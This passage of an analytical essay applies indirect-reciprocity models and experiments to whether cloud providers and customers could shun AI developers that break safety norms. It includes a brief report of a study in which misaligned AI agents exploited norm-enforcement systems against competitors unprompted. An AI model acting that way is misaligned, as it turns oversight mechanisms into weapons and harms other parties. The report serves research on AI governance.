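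The argument that refusal pays for itself fails in commerce, because a cloud provider that turns away a developer gives up a profit. This profit, *g*, is the difference between what the provider would earn from the developer and what it could earn from the next best use of the same computers. It may be much smaller than the value of the contract if another customer is waiting, but it could be most of that value if the computers would otherwise stand idle.

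In Panchanathan and Boyd's condition *wec* > 0, *c* is the cost of helping someone with a bad reputation. If helping that person instead brings a profit *g*, *c* becomes −*g* and the condition fails. The accidents that gave Shunners an advantage then favor companies that serve everyone.

The stability theorem of Glynatsi and colleagues can show what would replace the lost incentive. They do not consider profitable deals with violators, so what follows is an adaptation of their theorem. Replacing *c* with −*g* in the condition for norms that require refusal, and reversing the signs, gives

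(chance of a good rating after refusing − chance of a good rating after serving) × Δ*v* > *g*.

Under Stern Judging, a provider that refuses a violator gets a good rating with probability 1 − μ, where μ is the chance that the rater assigns the wrong rating. Suppose the rater notices a forbidden deal with probability *s* and otherwise believes that the provider refused. A provider that serves the violator then gets a good rating with probability *s*μ + (1 − *s*)(1 − μ). Subtracting this from 1 − μ leaves *s*(1 − 2μ), so the provider refuses only if

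*s*(1 − 2μ)Δ*v* > *g*.

Suppose a good rating is worth 10 to the provider, and the rater notices half of all forbidden deals and wrongly gives a bad rating to 5% of providers that refuse them. The provider then gets a good rating 95% of the time if it refuses and 50% of the time if it serves the violator. Refusing raises the expected value of its rating by 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, so the system deters only deals worth less than 4.5 to the provider.

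In this example, noticing more deals helps more than judging them more accurately. Eliminating all mistaken ratings would raise the limit only from 4.5 to 5, while noticing every deal would raise it to 9. To prevent a deal worth 6, the rater would have to notice more than two thirds of such deals. Even noticing every deal would not prevent those worth 9 or more.

The gain can also grow as shunning spreads. In the donation game, a donor saves the same *c* by refusing, however many others refuse. But a developer that has lost most of its suppliers may offer the remaining ones a higher price, and the last supplier to hold out would probably get the best offer. If the developer can pay a provider 4.5 more than the provider's next best customer would, it can get around the system.

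The refusal condition also rules out half of the leading eight norms. Under Standing, Simple Standing, L4 and Staying, its left side is zero for a good provider, so any profit is enough to make the provider serve the violator. Only Consistent Standing, L5, Stern Judging and Judging can make a good provider refuse.

These four differ in how they treat a provider that already has a bad rating. Only Stern Judging gives such a provider a reason to turn violators away. Under Consistent Standing, it can regain its good rating by serving another violator. Under L5 and Judging, its new rating is the same whether it serves the violator or not, so it serves the violator for the profit. Both norms originally tell a badly rated provider to refuse a violator, but that instruction could not hold if deals between them were profitable.

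This matters because badly rated companies could otherwise form a market of their own, where a developer expelled from the main market could still do business. Under L5, if a fifth of all parties had bad ratings and served each other, a good rating would be worth at least a fifth less than if nobody served badly rated parties.

### Why one rating can cover every level

If customers must punish a provider for serving a violator, someone may have to punish customers who don't, and someone else must punish those who fail to punish the customers. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) describes this infinite regress as a key limitation of metanorms.

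Suppose a rater kept three lists: developers that had broken safety norms, providers that served those developers, and customers that stayed with those providers. Companies would face no penalty for dealing with customers on the third list, so those customers would have no reputational reason to leave their providers. The providers would then have no reputational reason to drop the developers. A fourth list would have the same problem, because companies would face no penalty for dealing with those on it.

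Stern Judging avoids this problem by applying one rule to the developer, the provider, the bank and anyone who deals with the bank. Applying it requires only the current rating of the other party to a deal, not how that party got its rating, so there is no last level.

A single rating also links the punishment of violators to the punishment of those who keep dealing with them, a link that Axelrod had to assume. A bank that wants to keep its own rating has to treat a badly rated provider as it would a badly rated developer, even if it cares much less about the provider's offense.

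But each company still needs enough incentive of its own. Suppose a good rating is also worth 10 to the bank, and switching providers would cost it 6. With the same detection and error rates, the bank will stay with its current provider. If many customers are in this position, a good rating becomes worth less to the provider. Suppose the rating is worth 10 to the provider when all its customers act on ratings, and proportionally less when fewer do. Then more than two thirds of them must act on ratings to deter the provider from a deal worth 3.

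Some customers lose almost nothing by refusing to deal with a provider that serves a violator. A company choosing its first cloud provider might have two equally good offers, only one of them from such a provider. Its *g* is close to zero, so even a small concern for its own rating could decide its choice. Customers signing new contracts may therefore put pressure on a provider sooner than customers who would have to move their existing systems.

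### Paying for punishment in advance

An industry could collect money for enforcement before anyone breaks the norm, instead of asking each company to bear the cost of its own refusals. Researchers call this pool punishment. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) simulates it on a grid with three types of player. Punishers contribute to a public good and also pay β into a punishment fund. Cooperators contribute only to the public good, and defectors contribute to neither. The fund fines defectors γ and cooperators a fraction δ of that amount.

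The fund survives only if the fine for not paying into it is larger than the payment, that is, if δγ > β. The outcome changes abruptly at this threshold. In one comparison with β = 1 and δ = 0.5, cooperators eventually replaced all the punishers when γ was 1.99 (a fine of 0.995), but punishers eventually replaced all the cooperators when γ was 2.01 (a fine of 1.005).

In Perc's model, second-order free riders, who cooperate but refuse to pay for punishment, are a greater danger to the punishment fund than defectors. Under favorable conditions, the fund can cover its costs even when up to half the population defects, but not when even a small share are second-order free riders. Sanctioning these free riders is not always enough to sustain the fund. When fines are small and cooperation brings only modest benefits, there can be too many defectors for the fund to punish them all.

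Pool punishment thus needs a penalty for second-order free riders, those who leave enforcement to others, just as secondary shunning does. But they are easier to find under pool punishment because, as Dasgupta and Musolesi point out, payments made in advance reveal them even if nobody has broken the original norm. This could prevent the slow decline that Galan and Izquierdo found, because companies would have to show their support every year, even without a violation.

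The refusal condition suggests how large this advantage could be. In the example above, the rater noticed only half of all forbidden deals, so a rating worth 10 could deter deals worth up to 4.5. But a rater could easily see whether a company had paid its annual contribution, and if it caught every missed payment (*s* = 1), the same rating could enforce a contribution of up to 9.

An AI safety fund could use this money to compensate providers that refuse violators. If a deal were worth 6 to a provider and the threat to its rating offset 4.5 of that, a payment of just over 1.5 would make refusing the better choice. The fund could also help pay the rater, whose work benefits companies that contribute nothing to it. But providers would have an incentive to exaggerate their lost profits or claim compensation for customers they never had, so somebody would have to check the claims. Dasgupta and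 Musolesi describe a common fund as a first step toward centralized punishment. Whoever decided which refusals to compensate would have much of the power of a central enforcer.

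## What people and AI agents do in experiments

Stern Judging can make a cloud provider drop a profitable violator only if people think better of the provider for refusing the violator than for serving it. In most experiments, participants don't judge this way. They usually approve of anyone who helps, even someone who helps a bad party, and they tend to be neutral about someone who refuses to help a bad party.

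### How people judge those who deal with violators

In *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) tested whether people follow Scoring, which counts every refusal against the donor, or a standing rule, which excuses refusals to help a bad party. They observed 23 groups of seven people, some of which included a player who always refused to help. The results largely fitted Scoring and differed strongly from standing. Donors who refused to help these players were more generous to everyone else, which suggests that they expected even justified refusals to hurt their reputation.

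Milinski and colleagues suspected that standing demands too much working memory, because players must remember how each person treated others and what those others had done before. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) made the task easier by describing each case in writing. They ran three experiments in Japan, each with 200 people. In the first, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift. The worker is either hardworking and helpful or often skips shifts for selfish reasons, and the colleague either agrees or refuses. The second experiment was about giving personal advice, and the third was about giving money in a game.

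Participants rated the person who helped or refused on a scale from 3 to 15, with a midpoint of 9. The regression results of Yamamoto and colleagues imply these median scores:

| What the person did | Night shift | Personal advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good party | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helped a bad party | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad party | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refused a good party | 6 | 6 | 8 |

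Scores for refusing to help a bad party clustered around the median of 9, in the middle of the scale, so most participants seem to have withheld judgment rather than split between approval and condemnation. Participants rated helping a bad party two or three points higher than refusing to help one, the opposite of what Stern Judging requires.

In *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025) collected 1,850 responses to 18 versions of the night-shift story, in which the colleague also had a good, neutral or bad reputation. Helping raised a bad reputation to neutral and a neutral one to good, whoever received the help. Refusing lowered a reputation by one level, but refusing someone with a bad reputation left it unchanged. If people judged cloud providers this way, a provider with a neutral reputation would earn a good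 one by serving a violator and stay neutral by refusing.

This rule is a three-level version of Standing, one of the leading eight norms. In simulations by Yamamoto and colleagues, it could sustain almost complete cooperation, but only in a game where refusing saves the donor money. It would not stop a good provider from serving a violator when doing so is profitable.

In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Tateishi and Imada (2026) found a small penalty for helping a bad recipient. They divided 604 people in Japan into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, then asked them to rate 16 donors from 0 to 100. Donors who helped a bad recipient scored about 4 points lower than those who helped a good one. Donors who refused a bad recipient scored about 16 points higher than those who refused a good one. Even so, participants generally rated donors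 who helped bad recipients as good and those who refused them as neutral.

Participants penalized donors about 6 points more for helping a bad recipient when donor and recipient were both in the participant's own group than when both were in the other group. American customers might similarly judge an American provider more harshly for serving an American violator than a Chinese provider for serving a Chinese one. However, the experiment's groups were based on a shared taste in paintings, which is a much weaker bond than nationality.

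Tateishi and Imada also asked participants whether they would give money to each donor. Participants were less willing to give to a donor who had helped a bad recipient than to one who had helped a good recipient, as secondary shunning requires. But they were also less willing to give to a donor who had *refused* a bad recipient than to one who had refused a good recipient. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation for this. Perhaps the recipient's bad record counted against anyone who had met that recipient, as it does under the Shunning norm. No real money depended on the answers, and participants might have chosen differently if it had.

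In an earlier experiment by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, which Tateishi and Imada review, people were more likely to help donors who had helped good recipients than donors who had helped bad ones. They were also more likely to help donors who had refused bad recipients than donors who had refused good ones. These results are encouraging for secondary shunning, but they don't show that people help donors who refused a bad recipient more than donors who helped one.

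If providers were judged the way people were in Yamamoto and colleagues' experiments, a provider that dropped a violator would lose both money and reputation. But a real provider might get more credit than these experiments suggest. Observers may suspect that a colleague who refuses to take a night shift is lazy, but a provider that gives up a large contract has no such obvious selfish motive. People may also admire someone who does an unreliable colleague a favor, but not a company that sells computing power to a violator.

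### Support for those who punish

Secondary shunning also needs people to penalize those who fail to punish. Kiyonari and Barclay (2008), in *Cooperation in social dilemmas*, tested this in three experiments where people played a cooperative game and then could reward or punish each other. Participants readily rewarded those who had rewarded cooperators, or punished those who had not. But they did not reward people who had punished free riders, punish people who had failed to do so, or approve of punishers more than non-punishers. Customers might therefore be more willing to favor a provider that gives careful developers better terms than to leave one that serves a violator.

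Mathew (2017) notes that when experiments allow second-order punishment, many people punish enforcers instead of second-order free riders. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004) write in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* that people sometimes punish those who contribute the most, which is one reason individual punishment usually brings little or no net gain. The first provider to drop a violator might therefore lose customers for doing so.

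People behave differently when the rules penalize non-punishers automatically. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) had groups of five play a game where each person could put €0.50 into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 3.1 and divided it among the players. Before seeing who had contributed, players could also pay €0.50 for a "police" force that fined anyone who had put nothing in the pot.

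After ten rounds, the police also began to fine people who contributed to the pot but did not pay for the police. Support for the police then rose. In eight of the groups, players could also punish each other individually, but a majority paid for the police instead in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, on average. The police fined non-payers automatically, so players did not have to decide to punish them. A rater could similarly lower a provider's grade automatically for serving a violator, without waiting for customers to get angry.

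Stronger enforcement was expensive in groups that could use only the police. Their average earnings fell by about a third after the new fines began, because players paid for the police even when there was nobody to fine.

The order in which an enforcement fund punishes people may matter if the fund has little money. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, studied groups of four who could contribute to both a common project and a punishment fund. In one experiment, each token in the fund could remove only one token from a free rider, and cooperation was high only when the fund punished people who had not supported it before those who had not supported the project. When each token could remove three, the order no longer mattered. An AI safety fund with a small budget might therefore do better to pursue companies that fail to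 pay into it before pursuing developers that break safety norms.

Such a fund should also try to cover providers' losses from refusing violators without making shunning profitable. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* describes an experiment with 950 people in which one player could keep $20 or share it equally with another. In some versions, a third player could take away part of the first player's money. Cooperation fell when the third player could earn a bonus by punishing.

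### How language models judge

Companies may eventually let AI agents choose suppliers and partners. Secondary shunning would then depend partly on how language models judge those who deal with violators. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, tested 21 models on a set of 43,200 prompts. Each prompt described someone who helped or refused to help a person with a good or bad reputation, and asked the model to rate the first person as good or bad.

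Every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing them. The models differed mainly in how they judged the treatment of bad people. Most approved of helping them but varied in how they judged refusals, which put these models between Scoring and Simple Standing. Claude 3.5 Haiku was close to Scoring. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed Scoring with the Shunning norm, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging.

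In most model families, newer and larger versions moved from Scoring towards Simple Standing. They became more likely to excuse someone for refusing to help a bad person, but still did not condemn someone for helping one. A purchasing agent based on such a model would not judge a provider badly for serving a violator. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may judge differently.

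Pires and colleagues also simulated groups of 100 people who all used the same rule and shared the same ratings, with *b* five times *c*. The simulated people cooperated about 96% of the time under Stern Judging, 75% under Simple Standing, 51% under Scoring and 24% under the Shunning norm.

Instructions can change how models judge, but not always in the intended direction. When Pires and colleagues told a smaller set of models to maximize cooperation and reminded them that their ratings could influence others, the models moved towards Scoring, which penalizes a provider for dropping a violator. A company that wanted its purchasing agent to practice secondary shunning would probably have to state the rule explicitly. It would also have to check for bias, because nearly all the models' ratings varied with people's gender and apparent cultural background.

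### Gossip and enforcement among AI agents

AI agents can also learn from each other whom to avoid. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) told agents based on eight models to maximize their own long-term earnings in a donation game. No two agents met more than once, so they couldn't reward or punish a partner directly. In one version, each recipient posted a public message about how the donor had behaved.

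Without these messages, agents based on six of the eight models never helped anyone. With them, helping rates ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner. But when the agents knew which round was the last, most of the reasoning models refused to help even with gossip, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

Zhu and colleagues then added a greedy agent that never helped anyone. Depending on the model, the other agents helped it 0% to 31% of the time and helped each other 60% to 100% of the time. But in a second, similar game, agents based on three of the four chat models helped the greedy agent more often than they helped each other. These results concern primary shunning, because the experiment measured how agents treated the greedy agent, not how they treated agents that kept helping it.

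Cooperation also fell sharply for most models when the researchers replaced the gossip messages with a 1 or a 0 and did not say what these meant. A safety rater whose grades AI agents will use should therefore explain what each grade means and how to respond to it.

In two other studies, researchers gave agents a motive to enforce norms or protect their reputations. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) simulated eight agents who split restaurant bills and had an incentive to order expensive meals. The researchers told some agents to punish anyone who ordered an expensive meal and anyone who failed to punish such an order. These agents did so, and punishment helped establish the norm. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) found that the reach of gossip affected cooperation among learning agents, but these agents' rewards depended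 directly on their reputations. Neither study shows that AI agents would practice secondary shunning without such a motive.

Agents can also turn enforcement against their competitors. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement systems for competitive advantage, even when nobody had trained or told them to. More robust systems estimated each agent's reliability over time and increased penalties for repeated misbehavior. A rater of AI companies might similarly give less weight to sources that have misled it before.

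### From small games to large companies

Experiments with people usually involve very small stakes. In a typical one, *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, students played under pseudonyms and could give up 2 Swiss francs so that another student received 4. A cloud provider deciding whether to drop a developer could have billions of dollars at stake, and its managers answer to shareholders. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how customers, employees and the public would judge the provider than of what the provider would do.

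Companies have some advantages over students in a laboratory. They can look up a published rating instead of remembering who did what to whom, and they can adopt a written policy on which suppliers to avoid. But better information alone may not be enough, since Yamamoto and colleagues' participants had all the relevant facts and still gave no credit for refusing a bad party. Those participants, like Tateishi and Imada's, came from Japan, and Yamamoto and colleagues caution that people elsewhere may judge differently.

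Pseudonyms also protect participants from retaliation outside the game, but a developer would know which provider had dropped it and could sue or take other business away. In real encounters between strangers, *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) found that people did not punish serious violations more than minor ones, whether by confronting the violator or by withholding help. Punishment usually does increase with severity in laboratory experiments, but outside the laboratory people worried more about retaliation when the violation was worse. If companies have the same worry, a developer that skips its safety tests might face no more shunning than one that publishes its results a little late.

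## What happens when ratings are wrong or raters disagree

A company that accepts the risk of retaliation may still shun the wrong developer, because raters make mistakes. The damage depends on the assessment rule and on whether everyone shares the mistake.

### Errors in a shared rating

Suppose everyone uses the same ratings, the rater assigns the wrong one 5% of the time (μ = 0.05), and all parties help those rated good and refuse those rated bad. Stern Judging and Simple Standing both give a good rating for either action, so 95% of parties are rated good at any time. A developer with a mistaken bad rating loses help until its next rated action. The mistake raises the *b*/*c* ratio that these norms need, as Glynatsi and colleagues showed, but it does not spread, because everyone can see that the companies refusing the developer were refusing a party with a bad rating.

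The Shunning norm gives no credit for refusing a bad party. If a share *h* of parties is good, a donor meets a good recipient with probability *h* and then gets a good rating 95% of the time. Otherwise it meets a bad recipient, and only a mistake can give it a good rating. After the next round of ratings, the share of good parties is

*h*′ = 0.95*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*),

which settles at 50%. Any error rate above zero leads to the same result, and a more accurate rater only slows the decline. If everyone starts out good, the share falls to 75% in about seven rounds when 5% of ratings are wrong, and in about 34 rounds when 1% are. Scoring also leads to 50%, because it too gives a bad rating for refusing a bad party. A safety rater would make this mistake if it lowered a cloud provider's grade for having had a violator as a customer, even after the provider dropped the violator.

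Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017) simulated these rules in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, with 100 players, *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and 3% rates of both failed help and misjudgment. With shared ratings, players cooperated about 94% of the time under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, and about 55% under the Shunning norm. The 55% is probably an overestimate, because it averages only simulations in which cooperation exceeded one half. A rough calculation with the same error rates puts cooperation under Shunning at about a third.

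### How one disagreement spreads

In the next example, each observer keeps its own ratings. A bank and an insurer both use Stern Judging and consider everyone good until the bank misreads a developer's test report. Neither makes another mistake.

| Event | Bank's new rating | Insurer's new rating |
|---|---|---|
| The bank misreads the developer's report | Developer: bad | Developer: good |
| A cloud provider serves the developer | Provider: bad | Provider: good |
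| A chip supplier sells to the provider | Supplier: bad | Supplier: good |
| An investor refuses to fund the supplier | Investor: good | Investor: bad |

In each row after the first, the two observers see the same action and apply the same rule, but they disagree about the recipient's reputation and therefore about the donor's. If the bank then leaves the provider, the insurer sees an unprovoked refusal and considers the bank bad too.

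Under Simple Standing, the disagreement would have ended in the second row. Serving the developer is acceptable whether the developer is good or bad, so both observers would have approved of the provider. They would have disagreed only if the provider had refused.

Uchida and Sasaki (2013) explain in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* that Stern Judging has no mechanism for repairing such mismatches. The bank and the insurer can agree about the developer again once it deals with someone they rate the same way, but by then they may disagree about the provider. On average, disagreements pass to new parties as often as they disappear, and every new error adds to them.

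The effect on ratings is easiest to calculate if opinions are independent, meaning that one observer's view of a party reveals nothing about another's. Under Stern Judging, an observer approves of a donor if the two agree about the recipient. Both consider the recipient good with probability *h*², in which case the donor helps and the observer approves. Both consider it bad with probability (1 − *h*)², in which case the donor refuses and the observer again approves. Leaving out further errors,

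*h*′ = *h*² + (1 − *h*)².

Everyone being good (*h* = 1) is a solution, but any small departure from it grows. If 95% of ratings are good at first, the share falls to 91%, 83%, 72%, 59% and 52% over the next five rounds, then settles at one half. Adding errors does not change this end point. Uchida and Sasaki prove that, even without independence, Stern Judging ends at one half whenever observers miss some interactions or make individual mistakes.

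At that point, ratings are no more accurate than coin tosses. Half of a provider's observers approve whatever it does, so it gains nothing by serving good actors or refusing bad ones.

Simple Standing holds up better. An observer disapproves only if it considers the recipient good and the donor, considering the recipient bad, refuses. With independent opinions and μ = 0.05, this gives

*h* = 0.95 − 0.9*h*(1 − *h*),

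or about 81% good ratings. Greater accuracy also helps, since an error rate of 1% would raise the share to about 91%. Under Stern Judging it would stay at 50%.

But *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) proves that no norm that sustains cooperation is stable under these conditions, including Simple Standing. If opinions are independent, a donor can't use its own view of a recipient to predict how observers will judge its action, so it does best either to help everyone or to help no one. Under Simple Standing with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, helping brings an expected 2.2 in future benefits, which exceeds *c*, so a donor would help violators too.

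Okada and colleagues' simulations show how differently the rules perform when, on average, only one player observes each interaction:

| Assessment rule | Simulations in which defectors stayed a minority: shared ratings | Private ratings | Cooperation: shared ratings | Private ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 100% | 9% | 94% | 51% |
| Simple Standing | 100% | 77% | 94% | 93% |
| Staying | 100% | 97% | 94% | 95% |
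| Scoring | 75% | 72% | 90% | 96% |
| Shunning norm | 100% | 35% | 55% | None above one half |

The cooperation columns again leave out simulations with rates of one half or less. Simple Standing and Staying did well with private ratings partly because the population came to include people who help everyone. These people never refuse to help, so nobody can mistake a refusal by them for an attack. The remaining players still keep defectors out. In the AI industry, the equivalent would be a group of cloud providers that serve any developer, which secondary shunning is supposed to prevent.

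### Which of the leading eight survive

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested each of the leading eight norms with private ratings. In each simulation, 50 players could follow the norm being tested, help everyone or help no one, with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. Players saw 90% of interactions, misperceived 5% of what they saw, and tended to copy others who earned more.

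Schmid (2021) reprints the study in the doctoral thesis *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*. Players who helped no one were the most common type when the available norm was Simple Standing, L4, L5 or Stern Judging. Players who used Judging coexisted with them, but nobody cooperated. Standing and Staying became moderately common, and only Consistent Standing became the usual choice. Even with these three norms, the cooperation rate typically stayed below 70%.

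Of the three surviving norms, Consistent Standing is the most interesting for AI because only it condemns a good provider for serving a violator. But it was not fully stable. When *b* was between about 1.5 and 5 times *c*, it resisted invasion by players who helped everyone and players who helped no one, but not by a norm that was identical except that it condemned good parties for refusing bad ones.

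Schmid describes how small disagreements can split a population into groups that consider their own members good and all outsiders bad. Stern Judging can make such a split persist. When an American company refuses to help a Chinese one, American observers consider the refusal justified, while Chinese observers think it has wronged a good company. When it helps another American company, Chinese observers think it has helped a bad one. Each group's behavior therefore confirms the other's low opinion of it, and only an error can lead someone in one group to rate a member of the other as good.

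### Why costly refusal makes disagreement worse

Secondary shunning can deter profitable deals with violators only if its rule rates those deals as bad. But if serving a bad developer is bad and serving a good one is good, observers who disagree about the developer must also disagree about the provider. Simple Standing avoids this second disagreement but cannot deter the deals.

The refusal condition can show how much disagreement a system could tolerate. Suppose a share *p* of the provider's customers consider the developer bad and the rest consider it good. Under Stern Judging, a refusal improves the provider's rating with the customers who consider the developer bad and worsens it equally with the others. If all customers matter equally, the provider refuses only if

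*s*(1 − 2μ)(2*p* − 1)Δ*v* > *g*.

With the earlier numbers (Δ*v* = 10, *s* = 0.5 and μ = 0.05), the threat to the provider's rating deters deals worth up to 4.5 if all its customers consider the developer bad. The limit falls to 2.7 if 80% do and to zero if only half do. To prevent a deal worth 3, more than five sixths of the customers would have to consider the developer bad. In that case, the developer could protect its supply of computing power by convincing only a sixth of its provider's customers that it had kept the norm.

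### Giving everyone the same rating

The most direct remedy is a public body whose ratings everyone uses. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021) model one in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*. The body has *Q* members, each with its own opinions, and it announces that a party is good if more than a set share of the members think so. A strict body requires every member to think the party is good, while a tolerant one requires only one.

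In simulations with 50 players, *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and 2% error rates, the best body always had more than one member, but two were usually enough. Strict bodies worked best with Stern Judging and Simple Standing. Tolerant ones worked best with Scoring and the Shunning norm, probably because under those rules a single meeting with a bad party can set off a chain of refusals. With a tolerant body of at least two members, even the Shunning norm could produce as much cooperation as Stern Judging. In the model, people can also come to rely on such a body voluntarily, as they copy others who do better using its ratings.

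However, a strict body also condemns more of those who kept the norm. If two members each make independent mistakes 5% of the time, a strict body clears a violator by mistake only 0.25% of the time, but it wrongly condemns almost 10% of those who complied, compared with 5% for a single member. For an AI developer, a wrong rating could mean losing its main supplier, so a strict body would need a quick way to correct its mistakes.

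A public body also needs money and trust. Okada and colleagues note that people may leave others to pay for monitoring, which creates another kind of second-order free rider. If several bodies rate the same AI company differently, the bodies' customers will disagree again.

Murase and Hilbe show that observers don't need to agree completely. Their measure of agreement, *h*_G, is the probability that one observer considers a party good if another does. It equals *h* when opinions are independent and 1 when everyone shares the same ratings. For Stern Judging, their conditions imply that donors have enough reason to help parties they consider good only if

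*h*_G > ½(1 + *c*/(*b*(1 − 2μ))).

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and μ = 0.05, the minimum is about 69%.

Stern Judging does not reach that level even when everyone watches the same interactions. Individual mistakes still accumulate, and *h*_G stays at 50%. Under Simple Standing, the same transparency raises *h*_G to about 98% when 2% of judgments are wrong, but the norm is then stable only if *b* is between about one and two times *c*. A law making every cloud contract public would therefore not be enough for secondary shunning, because observers could read the same contracts and still disagree about which developers were bad.

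Gossip works better because people share opinions as well as facts. In the gossip model that Murase and Hilbe analyze, people repeatedly adopt each other's opinions of third parties, and enough gossip makes Stern Judging stable. In the AI industry, large customers could do something similar by comparing their lists of unacceptable suppliers. But Murase and Hilbe consider only people who act differently while judging by the same rule, so they don't show whether the system would stay stable if some people also judged differently.

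Artificial agents could offer another common reference point. In *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2025) add an agent with a fixed strategy to a simulated population with private ratings. All copies of the agent share the same opinions, and people judge it only by whether it helps, whatever they think of the recipient. People can therefore agree more easily about the agent, and then about those who help or refuse it. Even a small share of interactions with the agent increased cooperation under most of the norms and helped people tell cooperators from defectors.

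The simulated people adapted their strategies, but the study included no human participants. A widely used purchasing agent might play this role for AI companies if it applied one published list of violators everywhere, but any mistake in the list would then apply everywhere too.

### Making judgments less fragile

Other remedies leave ratings private but make each one depend less on a single observation. The most successful is "look twice, forgive once," which Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) propose in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*. An observer checks two of a party's past actions and rates it good if at least one of them was good.

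If one action passes with probability *x*, at least one of two passes with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)². Under Stern Judging with independent opinions and 5% errors, requiring only one of two actions to pass raises the share of good ratings in the earlier calculation from 50% to 99.7%. If both have to pass, the share falls to about a third, because the second action gives observers another chance to find something wrong.

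Michel-Mata and colleagues found the same pattern in a full evolutionary model with *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and 2% error rates. Forgiving observers could resist both people who always helped and people who never did, and they cooperated with each other more than 99.8% of the time, while the strict version failed. Forgiveness also worked when some people used Scoring and others used Stern Judging, with cooperation above 97.5% once everyone was a discriminator. This is encouraging because most people in experiments judge more like Scoring than Stern Judging. However, forgiving observers could not take over a population in which almost nobody helped, so they don't solve the problem of getting cooperation started.

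The rule also works better for everyday cooperation than for AI safety. If one of a cloud provider's thousand customers is a violator, an observer who checks two contracts at random and forgives one bad contract would almost never condemn the provider. The provider could keep the violator's business at practically no risk to its rating. To catch this, a rater would have to look specifically at deals with violators and check each deal twice for mistakes instead of excusing one bad deal.

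Graded scores have a similar advantage and a similar weakness. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) let each observer add a point for a good action and subtract one for a bad action, within a range such as −5 to 5, and treat anyone with a score of at least 0 as good. One mistaken judgment might lower a score from 3 to 2, which changes nobody's behavior. With these scores, four of the leading eight norms kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misperceived 10% of actions. Populations also recovered from a disagreement faster than with simple good and bad ratings.

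But a developer with a score of 5 could break the norm five times in a row without losing its good standing. Leading developers release few major models, so those five violations could be spread over years. A rater could subtract more points for serious violations, but a false accusation of a serious violation would then do as much harm as under a simple rating.

Schmid's thesis concludes from this work that a norm should not be "gullible," meaning that it should not let bad parties become good too easily. Stern Judging is gullible because a bad party can become good by refusing another bad party. In the donation game, a defector would have refused anyway, so the refusal is not evidence that it has changed. The problem may be less serious for cloud providers, because a provider that refuses a violator gives up profit.

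Generosity is less promising. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a third of the population used the Standing strategy, a third always helped and a third never did, with 5% perception errors. Without generosity, Standing players considered each other bad 11.6% of the time and considered players who never helped good 7.5% of the time. When Standing players excused 5% of the actions they would normally condemn, these figures rose to 12.5% and 13.9%. Each player forgave at random and in private, which created new disagreements.

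Occasionally helping a bad party worked slightly better, since others could see the help. It reduced how often Standing players rated each other bad to 10.9%, but it did not produce full cooperation in noisy conditions. This suggests that a rater of AI companies should announce any amnesty publicly, so that all customers forgive the same developer at the same time.

In *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024) found that cooperation generally fell when observers allowed for their own mistakes, except under Scoring. These observers knew the error rates and how common good people were, and they used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a donor was good. When good people are rare, such an observer suspects that even an apparently good action was a mistake, which makes good ratings rarer still. Optimistic beliefs about others generally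 reduced cooperation further, while pessimism sometimes increased it.

People can also rely on their own experience. Schmid found that successful strategies used information about others' interactions only when it was reliable enough, and otherwise relied on direct experience. *Reputation or personal experience* describes simulations in which cooperation was more resilient when agents could use both sources. A bank learns from experience whether its cloud provider is reliable and charges fair prices, but it will rarely learn this way that the provider serves a violator or that a developer skipped a safety test. For AI safety, it would therefore still depend mostly on ratings.

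## How accurately AI developers can be rated

Imperfect ratings can make safety worthwhile for a developer, but only if they are right often enough to offset its cost. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) calculate the required accuracy.

### The accuracy that makes safety pay

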